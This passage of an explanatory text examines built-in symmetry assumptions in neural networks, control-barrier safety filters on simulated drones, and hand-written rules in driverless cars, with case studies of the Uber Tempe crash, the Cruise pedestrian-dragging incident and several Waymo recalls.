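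The networks learned to exploit this flaw. Their last layers became less equivariant during training, even on microscope images of tissue, which have no natural way up. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network with the flaw scored 94.8% on upright pictures, compared with 93.4% for an exactly equivariant one. When Edixhoven and colleagues averaged the scores over all four quarter-turns, the flawed network fell to 79.2% and the exact one stayed at 93.4%. An ordinary network fell from 93.2% to 52.7%.

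Small violations can also build up when a network predicts one step at a time. *Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) shows that if each step breaks a symmetry by at most ε, then M steps can break it by as much as Mε in a stable system. A violation of 0.001 per step could reach 1 after a thousand steps. In an unstable system, the total violation can grow exponentially. A network with exact symmetry has no violation to accumulate.

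### Deciding how much symmetry to assume

An approximate symmetry can be worth imposing when data are scarce. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, worked this out for a single linear layer acting on d values arranged in a circle. Without symmetry, the layer has d² weights to learn. With full rotational symmetry it has d. If σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of examples and ε² the error caused by imposing the symmetry, the two options have roughly these errors:

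no symmetry: σ²d²/n

full symmetry: σ²d/n + ε²

They are equal when n = σ²d(d − 1)/ε². With d = 10, σ² = 1 and ε² = 0.1, this is 900 examples. The symmetric layer predicts better with fewer examples, and the unrestricted layer predicts better with more. The researchers proved that, for typical violations of the symmetry, partial symmetry is never strictly the best choice in this model. But deep networks are not linear, and learned relaxation did well in the experiments described above.

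The engineer needs to know ε to use the formula, but ε is usually uncertain. Jeong, Jang and Kim (2026) offer a way to look for violations of the symmetry in *Asymmetry Tunneling Beyond Adaptive Equivariance Relaxation*. They attach an unrestricted side path to a strictly equivariant network and shrink the path's contribution as the training loss falls. If the path stays active anyway, the data may contain something the symmetry rules out.

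For simulated charged particles, whose laws of motion are the same in every direction, the side path's signal shrank to 0.8% of the main network's and did not improve predictions. For recordings of a person running, it stayed at 35%, and the error fell from 33.9 to 22.8. For pedestrians, the side path remained weakly active in four of five data sets, but predictions improved in some and got worse in others.

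A wrong symmetry is easier to detect than many of the errors in earlier sections because it often lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), imposing too much symmetry made predicted labels less accurate. The paper also warns against relying on calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), because one wrong symmetry left calibration unchanged while halving accuracy on the digits the model should have been able to identify. Even a drop in accuracy is visible only by comparison, so someone who had only the invariant network for printed digits might have been satisfied with its 92.5% accuracy.

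In reinforcement learning, a symmetry that fails in one place can cause errors elsewhere. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a space that looks the same after a quarter-turn, apart from one obstacle. An equivariant agent that learns to move freely on a clear side will try the same move on the side with the obstacle and hit it.

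The error spreads because the agent estimates the value of each position partly from the positions it can reach next. If the wrong symmetry adds an error of at most δ to each update, the final values can be off by as much as δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step's value, or 100δ when γ = 0.99.

Chang and colleagues therefore train two models to predict what each action will do, one equivariant and one unrestricted. Where their predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the agent switches to an unrestricted policy, and it keeps the symmetry everywhere else. In simulated navigation, walking and object-handling tasks, this method did better than imposing or relaxing the symmetry everywhere. But both models learn from the agent's experience, so they may not reveal an obstacle in a place the agent has never visited.

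## A safety filter with the wrong model of a drone

The robots in the previous section learned by trial and error, and nothing checked their actions before they moved. A safety filter adds such a check. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a filter that works with any learning algorithm, even one with no safety guarantee, and changes the algorithm's actions as little as necessary. But the filter can protect the system only if its model predicts the system's behavior well enough.

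### How the filter works

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that is zero or more while the system is within its limits and negative once it is outside them. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes safety as never leaving the *safe set*, which contains every state where h is at least zero. Suppose a drone has to stay at least 1 metre above the ground. Then

h = altitude − 1

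and the safe set is every altitude of 1 metre or more.

The filter has to act before the drone reaches this floor, so it limits how quickly h can fall. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, write the condition as

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

Here γ is the largest share of the remaining distance that the drone may use in one step, and c is the margin for prediction errors.

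In a very simple model, the action u is the change in altitude over the next step. At 1.4 metres, h is 0.4. With γ = 0.5 and no margin, the next h must be at least 0.2, so the drone must stay at or above 1.2 metres. If the controller proposes a descent of 0.3 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.2, the smallest correction that meets the condition. It leaves a proposed descent of 0.1 metres unchanged. With a margin of 0.05, the predicted altitude must be at least 1.25 metres, so the filter allows a descent of only 0.15. The drone can then end up to 5 cm lower than predicted and still satisfy the original condition.

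(A real drone's motors change its vertical speed first and its altitude later, so filters for drones also take speed into account.)

Sometimes no available action meets the filter's condition. At 1.04 metres, with the same margin, the predicted altitude must be at least 1.07 metres, so the drone has to climb 3 cm in one step. If its motors can lift it only 2 cm, it cannot meet the condition. Engineers usually let the filter break the condition then, by an amount called *slack*, and penalise slack heavily to keep it as small as possible.

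Under this condition, h keeps at least half its value at each step, provided that the drone starts inside the safe set, the filter never needs slack, and the model never overestimates the next h by more than c. So h never becomes negative, and the drone never crosses the floor, whatever the controller proposes. A larger margin covers larger model errors but makes slack more likely.

If the error is larger than the margin, the filter can still limit how far the drone goes below the floor. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set. In the example, suppose the drone ends each step 8 cm lower than predicted, the margin is 5 cm, and the controller keeps trying to descend. Each step then halves h and subtracts 0.03. From 0.4, h falls to 0.17, 0.055 and −0.0025, so the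 drone crosses the floor on the third step. It eventually settles 6 cm below the floor. For a steady error e, the final value is h = (c − e)/γ.

### Margins that covered 3% of the errors

In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) tested filters of this kind on simulated drones. The drones had to hold a position or follow a path, either in a vertical plane (2D) or in three dimensions (3D). The study also included a pole balanced on a cart and two simulated running bodies, Walker and HalfCheetah.

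The filter's model came from flight data. It computes a long list z of quantities from the drone's state, chosen so that a linear equation roughly predicts their next values:

next z = Az + Bu

The matrix B describes how the motor commands u affect each quantity. A and B come from data, but they are built-in structure for the controller because the engineer fixes them before the controller starts to learn.

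The researchers measured the model's errors on flights by the controller that had collected the data, and set the margin large enough to contain 95% of them. They then trained new controllers by reinforcement learning and measured the *coverage*, the share of errors that stayed within the margin, on the new controllers' flights. The left half of this table shows the results, and the right half shows a second attempt with better data.

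| Task | Original data: median coverage | Original data: lowest | Better data: median coverage | Better data: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D drone, holding position | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| 2D drone, following a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| 3D drone, holding position | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| 3D drone, following a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
| Walker | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 0% | 53% | 2% |

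### A motor with the wrong sign

In the original data, the controller nearly always responded to the same state in the same way, so the data could not show which effects came from the state and which came from the motors. The food and insulin records had the same problem.

A small example shows how this can reverse a sign. Suppose a drone's vertical speed v follows the rule

next v = v + 0.1u

and the controller always sets u = −2v. Every recorded step then satisfies next v = 0.8v. The model next v = 0.6v − 0.1u fits those records perfectly too, because −0.1 × (−2v) adds back the missing 0.2v. According to this model, more thrust makes the drone sink.

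Adding random variation to the actions makes the two models' predictions differ by 0.2 times the added amount. Variation of 0.02 produces a difference of 0.004, which other errors could easily hide. Variation of 0.3 produces a difference of 0.06.

Kushwaha and Biron found errors like this in a real fit. The original controller had added noise to its actions with a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.05. In one model, the estimated effects of the motors were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The −238% error means the model had the last motor pushing the drone in the wrong direction, with 1.38 times its true strength.

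A larger margin would not have fixed the filter. When the researchers recalculated the margins to cover the errors on the new controllers' flights, the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, which was too much for the motors. The researchers divide the correction the motors can supply by the size of the margin, and treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. The ratios fell to 0.71 and 1.9. Strong motors would not have solved the problem either, because a filter that has a motor's direction wrong can push the drone towards the limit when trying to push it away.

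The researchers raised the noise to 0.3 and collected the data again. They also corrected the treatment of angles, because one drone had turned past 180 degrees, causing a jump of 6.15 radians in the records that distorted the whole fit. With these changes, median coverage on the drone tasks rose to between 88% and 96%, and two repetitions with new data gave similar results. Coverage stayed low for Walker and HalfCheetah, probably because this kind of model represents foot impacts poorly.

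Low coverage does not necessarily lead to accidents, because an error matters only when the drone is so close to a limit that the filter might need to act. The best filtered drones were that close on at most 3% of steps. High coverage does not guarantee safety either, since the margin can still fail on one of those steps.

### Filters compared with trained caution

Engineers can also make a controller cautious through training. Kushwaha and Biron compared four agents that used the same learning algorithm. The first had the filter with the improved model. The second lost a fixed amount of reward for breaking a limit. The third had a penalty that adjusted automatically during training to keep violations at about 1% of steps, and the fourth had no protection.

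In the drone and pole tasks under ordinary conditions, the filtered agents never broke a limit that the filter protected. The two kinds of penalty-trained agent broke one in at most 1% of drone episodes and in 1 to 10% of pole episodes. The filtered agents also followed paths better with the 3D drone, scoring 213, compared with 192 for agents trained with the fixed penalty and 204 for those trained with the adjusted one.

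(Earlier versions of the paper had claimed a 96.8% reduction in violations on drone path following. The researchers withdrew the figure after an audit. The benchmark had silently started about two thirds of the 3D episodes outside the angle limit, and the path itself required the drone to exceed its speed limit 41% of the time.)

They then changed the drone without changing the filter or the agents. It became 5% heavier, 5% lighter, or subject to a steady downward force equal to 3% of its weight. The table shows the percentage of 3D episodes in which each agent broke a protected limit:

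| Agent | Heavier, holding position | Heavier, following a path | Lighter, holding position | Lighter, following a path | Force, holding position | Force, following a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 100 | 100 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty | 65 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Adjusted penalty | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No protection | 100 | 100 | 61 | 0 | 18 | 69 |

With the heavier drone, the filtered agents broke the altitude limit in every episode. The agents trained with a fixed penalty did better, perhaps because they had learned to stay further from the limits, which would also explain their lower scores in ordinary conditions. Under the downward force, the filter was completely reliable, unlike the fixed penalty. But agents with the adjusted penalty matched the filter there and beat it on the lighter drone, so the table does not show a general advantage for either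 approach.

### An accurate model of a different drone

To check whether the learned model was causing the failures, Kushwaha and Biron replaced it with the simulator's own equations for the normal drone. The equations' errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller in ordinary flight, but the heavier 3D drone still broke the altitude limit in every episode. The better model clearly helped in only one case, when the lighter drone was holding its position, where unsafe episodes fell from 26% to 4%.

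The equations are accurate for the normal drone, but they predict that normal hovering thrust will also keep the heavier drone level, when it actually sinks. The motors make this worse because they can produce only 90 to 110% of normal hovering thrust. A drone that is 5% heavier needs 105% to stay level, which leaves 5 percentage points for climbing instead of the usual 10. The downward force leaves 7 percentage points.

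The researchers attribute the failures to the change in the drone and the weak motors, but weak motors alone cannot explain them. The agents with the fixed penalty kept the same heavy drone above the limit in about a third of episodes. In a later test, the researchers tried different margins for the filtered agents on a mix of conditions that included the heavier drone, and chose larger ones. Only 0 to 16% of the heavy episodes were then unsafe, so the motors were usually strong enough if the filter acted early.

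A larger margin helped here but not in the earlier case because the models were wrong in different ways. The heavier drone behaves much like the example with a steady error, where raising c above e keeps the drone above the floor. A model with a motor's direction reversed produces the wrong correction, and a larger margin increases that correction.

A filter can also make a system more sensitive to model errors. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) tested a filter that limits how fast an aircraft pitches up or down. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits, but whenever it intervened, a small extra delay or an error in the strength of the controls could have made the system unstable.

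A filter can also change its model during the flight. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter a large set of candidate models with, for example, different payloads and winds. At each step, the filter ranks the models by how well they predicted the last few movements, then chooses an action that is safe according to every model that did nearly as well as the best one. On a real miniature drone with a swinging payload, the filter with many models stayed within its limit, while one with a single fixed model did not.

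The guarantee for this method requires that at least one candidate model be no more optimistic than the real drone, and that the filter keep that model in use. Nobody can tell during a flight which candidate that is, so AL-Sunni and colleagues chose the cut-off for "nearly as well" by experiment. The guarantee also requires an action that satisfies all the remaining models at once, which again depends on whether the motors are strong enough.

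### Limits without a rule

On the 3D drone, the filter covered the altitude floor and, when the drone was holding its position, its heading and turning rate. The task also limited speed, tilt and other quantities, but the filter had no barrier functions for these. The filtered agents broke at least one of the task's limits on 6.3% of steps when holding position and 12.6% when following a path. The unprotected agents did so on 7.0% and 12.2%, so the filter made little difference for these limits. The penalty-trained agents broke none of them, because their penalty applied to every limit.

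Adding barrier functions helped only partly. Protecting heading and pitch on the path-following task reduced violations from 12.6% to 8.1% of steps. When the researchers tried to protect forward speed as well, the filter could not enforce the new limit, and the drone broke a protected limit in about a fifth of episodes.

Combining the filter with the adjusted penalty worked much better. The 3D agents then broke no limits in ordinary conditions, though their performance dropped slightly. Kushwaha and Biron did not report results for this combination with the heavier drone.

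Agents can learn caution from the filter if it is active during training. The researchers took away some reward whenever the filter changed an agent's action, because 4 of 10 agents on the pole task had learned nothing without this penalty. In one failed run, the filter turned 55% of the possible actions into the same one, so the agent could not learn which of them was better. The penalty also discouraged agents from relying on the filter. When the researchers switched the filter off after training, the drone agents broke protected limits in at most 2.1% of episodes on average.

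*SAFTER* (2026) reports a similar result for robots moving among obstacles. Agents trained with its filter succeeded in 99.7% of trials with the filter on and 95.1% with it off.

### A filter that coped with a slippery track

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, November 2026) gives a more favourable picture of filters with a wrong model. The study simulated a small race car on a track full of obstacles. A planner chose the car's actions by comparing 50 sampled plans, and a filter corrected them. The filter's model was learned from data with widely varied, random actions, which avoids the problem that gave the drone's motor the wrong sign.

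The filter treated a state as safe only if the model predicted that at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres would prevent a crash. This matters at high speed, when a car that hasn't hit anything may already be unable to stop or turn in time. Above 4 metres per second, a crash was already unavoidable in about 4% of the states that looked safe from distance alone.

The researchers trained everything on a surface with a friction of 1.0, then made the track more slippery without telling the filter. They used 16 track layouts:

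| Friction | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached the goal, planner alone | Reached the goal, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

With so few layouts, the evidence is suggestive at best. If the filter made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But the filter clearly did not collapse as the drone's did.

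The tyres usually had grip to spare, while the drone's motors had almost nothing in reserve, which probably explains much of the contrast. The filter limited sideways acceleration to 80% of what the tyres could provide at a friction of 1.0. At 0.85, the tyres can still provide that much. At 0.70 they can't, but the planner's routes rarely required it. In its normal speed range, they required more than 90% of the available grip on only 4 to 5% of steps.

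In the same paper, Vamsi and colleagues tested a hand-written filter based on a simpler vehicle model that ignores loss of tyre grip and the delay before the motor and steering respond. At 4 metres per second on the normal surface, the planner alone was unsafe on 12 of 200 layouts. Adding the hand-written filter raised this to 70, while adding the learned filter reduced it to 0. The two filters also defined safety differently, so the simpler vehicle model may not explain the whole difference.

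Even the learned filter fails at 6 metres per second, when the front tyres lose grip and the filter steers the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues say this happens because the filter plans only one step ahead. Kushwaha and Biron saw a similar failure with a robot that had to turn before it could drive away from a corridor wall. Its model was accurate and every limit had a barrier function, yet 26% of filtered episodes were unsafe, compared with 16% for agents trained with the adjusted penalty. Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed a filter that plans further ahead. It allows an action only if it can use the model to find a route of several steps back to a region known to be safe, but errors in the model can build up along the route.

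### Certification by fresh trials

Kushwaha and Biron also offer a way to judge a filter without trusting its model, which is to run the finished controller and filter together in new episodes and count the failures. The engineer first chooses an acceptable risk, say 5% of episodes, and a list of margins to try, starting with the largest. For each margin, the engineer calculates how likely such a low number of failures would be if the true risk were 5%. For one failure in 100 episodes, the probability is

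0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037

This is below 0.05, so the margin passes. With two failures, the probability is about 0.118 and the margin does not pass. The engineer stops at the first margin that fails and uses the last one that passed. The engineer tests each margin on new episodes because changing the margin changes how the drone flies and therefore which model errors it encounters. The chance of certifying a margin with a true risk above 5% is then at most 5%.

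The researchers used 300 episodes for each margin, which allows up to eight failures. Of 80 filtered agents, 68 passed. In 200 further episodes each, no certified agent was unsafe more than 4% of the time. All 20 drone agents that used the learning algorithm from the earlier comparison passed with no margin.

The test can also be run on agents without a filter. All 40 penalty-trained drone agents passed this way, so they did not need the filter to be certified. The filter made more difference to agents that had not been trained to be cautious. None of the ten unprotected pole agents passed alone, but all ten passed with a filter. Across all tasks, 78 of 120 agents passed without a filter and 114 passed with one. On the running tasks, however, unprotected agents passed only because the filter slowed them down, which cut their average score from 7,267 to 543.

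A certificate applies to one fixed controller in the conditions of the test. It no longer holds if the controller learns anything more, and a certificate from flights of the normal drone doesn't cover a heavier one. The engineer can include heavier drones in the test, as Kushwaha and Biron did when they drew each episode at random from normal flight and five kinds of disturbance. Of 20 filtered drone agents, 19 passed. But in a mixed test, the 5% limit applies to the failure rate across all six conditions. If the conditions are equally common, an agent could fail in 30% of the heavy episodes and still meet the limit, provided it never failed in the others.

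The order of testing can also cause problems. On the pole task, the filter's conditions could not all be met at the largest margin, so every agent failed at the first step and the smaller margins went untested. The researchers had to start again with a second list, which doubles the permitted chance of a wrong certificate to 10%.

### Certification during operation

Trakas and colleagues test margins while the robot is working. Their method starts with a large margin that the engineer already knows is safe and switches to a smaller one when there is enough evidence for it, as measured by an *e-value*.

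Suppose the engineer wants to show that the model's error exceeds a certain margin on fewer than 10% of steps. The e-value starts at 1. After every step, the software multiplies it by 1.05 if the error stayed within the margin and by 0.55 if it did not. If the error actually exceeded the margin 10% of the time, the average multiplier would be

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the e-value would not grow on average, and the chance of its ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. The margin therefore earns a certificate when the e-value reaches 20. That takes 62 good steps in a row, and each bad step cancels about 12 good ones. Unlike the test with a fixed number of episodes, this one lets the engineer look at the result after every step, and the steps don't have to be independent of one another.

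In 200 simulated trips through a maze, one version of the method cut the average margin to about half its starting value and shortened the trip from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The researchers set a 30% limit on the chance that the error would exceed the margin at any step. Their method never went over this limit, but two existing methods that adjust the margin to achieve the right failure rate on average went over it at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of trips.

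The guarantee depends on knowledge that an engineer may not have. The starting margin must be large enough for any error the robot could meet, yet small enough that the filter can always find an action. If a drone is heavier than expected, a margin chosen for its normal weight may be too small, and the drone's motors may not be able to support a larger one. The engineer also needs to know how fast the risk can rise, because a certificate shows only that the risk was low at some past moment, and the drone could have picked up a load since then.

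The limit also applies to single steps, so it guarantees little about a whole trip. If the chance of an excessive error is 30% at each step, the chance of at least one in five steps can be as high as 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Adding the 20% chance of a wrong certificate that the researchers allowed in this test raises the upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set above 100%. The filter did far better than that bound in the maze, where the robot approached obstacles faster than the barrier condition allows on 7.4% of steps.

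## Hand-written rules in driverless cars

Like a drone with a safety filter, a driverless car combines trained software with rules that people wrote. Its failures, though, happen on public roads and leave public records. In the United States, federal investigators reconstruct some crashes from the cars' data, and companies file recall reports that describe software defects.

### From sensors to a driving plan

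A driverless car detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software then classifies each object, usually with trained networks, predicts where it will go and plans a path that avoids it. Engineers can write rules by hand for prediction and planning, such as how each type of object normally moves and what the car must do in an emergency. These rules are hard constraints, but most of them act on the output of the software that detects and classifies objects, so a sensible rule can produce a dangerous action if that output is wrong.

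The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, described one such design after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, bicyclists, pedestrians and "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its type:

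- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane.
- An object of type "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.
- Whenever an object's type changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

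The last rule may have been meant to keep the software from confusing two objects that were close together. The NTSB does not say which parts of the software Uber had trained, but it describes these rules as features of the design.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself along a road with a 45 mph speed limit. A 49-year-old woman was walking across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle, at a place with no crosswalk. The car's data show what the software did:

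| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Type assigned | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
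| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

(The car lost a little speed before the alarm because it was approaching a planned right turn.)

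The software tracked the woman throughout, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel up the left lane, beside the car and out of its way.

The car could have predicted the danger from her earlier positions. At 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds, she was entering the left through lane, which began roughly 20 feet from that kerb, judging by the road's dimensions. She had covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds. At that pace, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in another 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before the car arrived. The recorded data show her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. When the car could have made this prediction, it was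 243 feet away, and it could have stopped in about 140 feet even with the gentle braking its rules allowed.

The software also made no allowance for people who cross away from crosswalks, so its rule was incomplete, like a drone's filter that covers altitude but not speed. People at Uber knew about the hazard, since the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and operators told investigators that they routinely met them. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. But a goal for jaywalkers would not have helped on its own that night, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

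### One second without braking

Uber limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, although the car was capable of about 9 on that road. Uber also limited *jerk*, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed.

If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software declared an emergency and held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. Uber expected the human operator to take over during that second, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

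If the hazard remained after the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The software defined an emergency as a situation that braking within its limits could not resolve, so after the delay the car would usually brake hard only if the other object had moved or the software had revised its prediction.

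Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the woman. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within both limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20. With no delay and this higher limit, the car would have hit her at about 20 to 25 mph, which is much less likely to kill. The larger mistake was failing to predict her path in the preceding four seconds.

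### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

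The agency also criticised Uber's decision to depend on that operator. People tend to watch a machine less closely the more reliable it is. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

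The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The faulty rules were one part of the cause, and they mattered so much because Uber had removed or weakened most of the other protections.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it and to allow for jaywalking. It also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to soften an impact. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version of the software, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The simulation cannot show how much the new rules contributed, because the newer software also classified the pedestrian correctly.

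### A pullover with a person under the car

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a rule made a driverless car move when it should have stayed still, unlike the Tempe rule, which had kept a car from acting. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which was one lane over (Carrier Management, 2024). The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). It hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

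Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises the findings. Before the collision, the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the vehicle that hit her. Afterwards, it classified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this decision to three software errors: failing to detect where the woman was, misjudging which part of the car had hit her and getting the car's own position wrong.

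Cruise gave a similar account in its recall notice, which covered 950 vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, quotes Cruise as writing that the collision detection software could make a car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise added that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

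Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. But dragging a person is far worse than staying in the lane unnecessarily. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should move only if the chance that someone is beneath it is below 1 in 1,000. A rule that depends only on a label such as "side impact" can't account for that chance, because it produces the same action whether the classifier was 60% or 99.99% sure. A better rule would require positive evidence that the space under and around the car is clear before the car moves.

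The evidence about this crash has some limits. Cruise commissioned the investigation, and the published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted (Koopman, 2024). Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that led the wider review, had both Cruise and GM as clients (Smith, 2024). Still, the central finding was damaging to Cruise, and Cruise's recall notice supports that finding.

Some regulators could easily have missed the rule's part in the crash. Fortune reports that in early communications with some of them, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Someone who relied on that account would have thought the car responded correctly after the impact.

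### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled the software in 672 vehicles.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for a car to hit a pole. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path. Nothing else near the pole was something the car would have avoided.

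Waymo did not define the damage score or say whether engineers wrote the formula or a network learned it. The score presumably estimated how much harm hitting an object would do, which would let a car drive through a plastic bag without swerving. The map is more clearly built-in structure, and a hard edge marked on it would have kept the car away from the pole regardless of the pole's score.

A failure that requires four conditions can look rarer than it is if the conditions tend to occur together, as they probably do in an alley. Poles there may stand level with the driving surface and with little around them, and a car that pulls over has to move towards the side where they stand. If the conditions were instead independent and each held in one encounter out of a hundred, all four would coincide in one encounter out of 100 million.

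Waymo corrected both the map and the software's response to poles. If it had corrected only the score for this type of pole, the car would still have depended on that score wherever the map had a similar gap.

### Giving way to a school bus

A built-in rule can also work for a long time and then fail because another part of the software changes. In the US, drivers generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on too early.

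Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced this to features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus moved on if its software determined that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The cars already had these features, but the problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that a car was blocking a vehicle when the car should have stayed where it was.

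Both rules were reasonable, since cars should stop for school buses and should not block them. But the design let the second rule override the first, and before the August release the software had apparently never produced the prediction that would expose this. An engineer could therefore have missed the problem by testing the rules with the old prediction method, or by testing only the new method's accuracy.

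Waymo learned of 12 police citations connected with the behaviour, but no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that avoiding a blockage no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing its software update, and that the agency is now investigating whether the update was adequate. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

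The incidents after the repair suggest that the conflict between the two rules was not the only reason Waymo's cars passed stopped buses, or that the update did not fully resolve it. The update could still have lowered the rate of incidents even if their number rose, because the faulty release was in use for about three months, while NHTSA's review ran for almost a year after the repair.

### Rules as repairs

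Companies also use hand-written rules to contain problems they have not yet solved. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives no cause for the failure. On the same day, Waymo barred its cars from driving where and when faster roads had a high risk of flooding.

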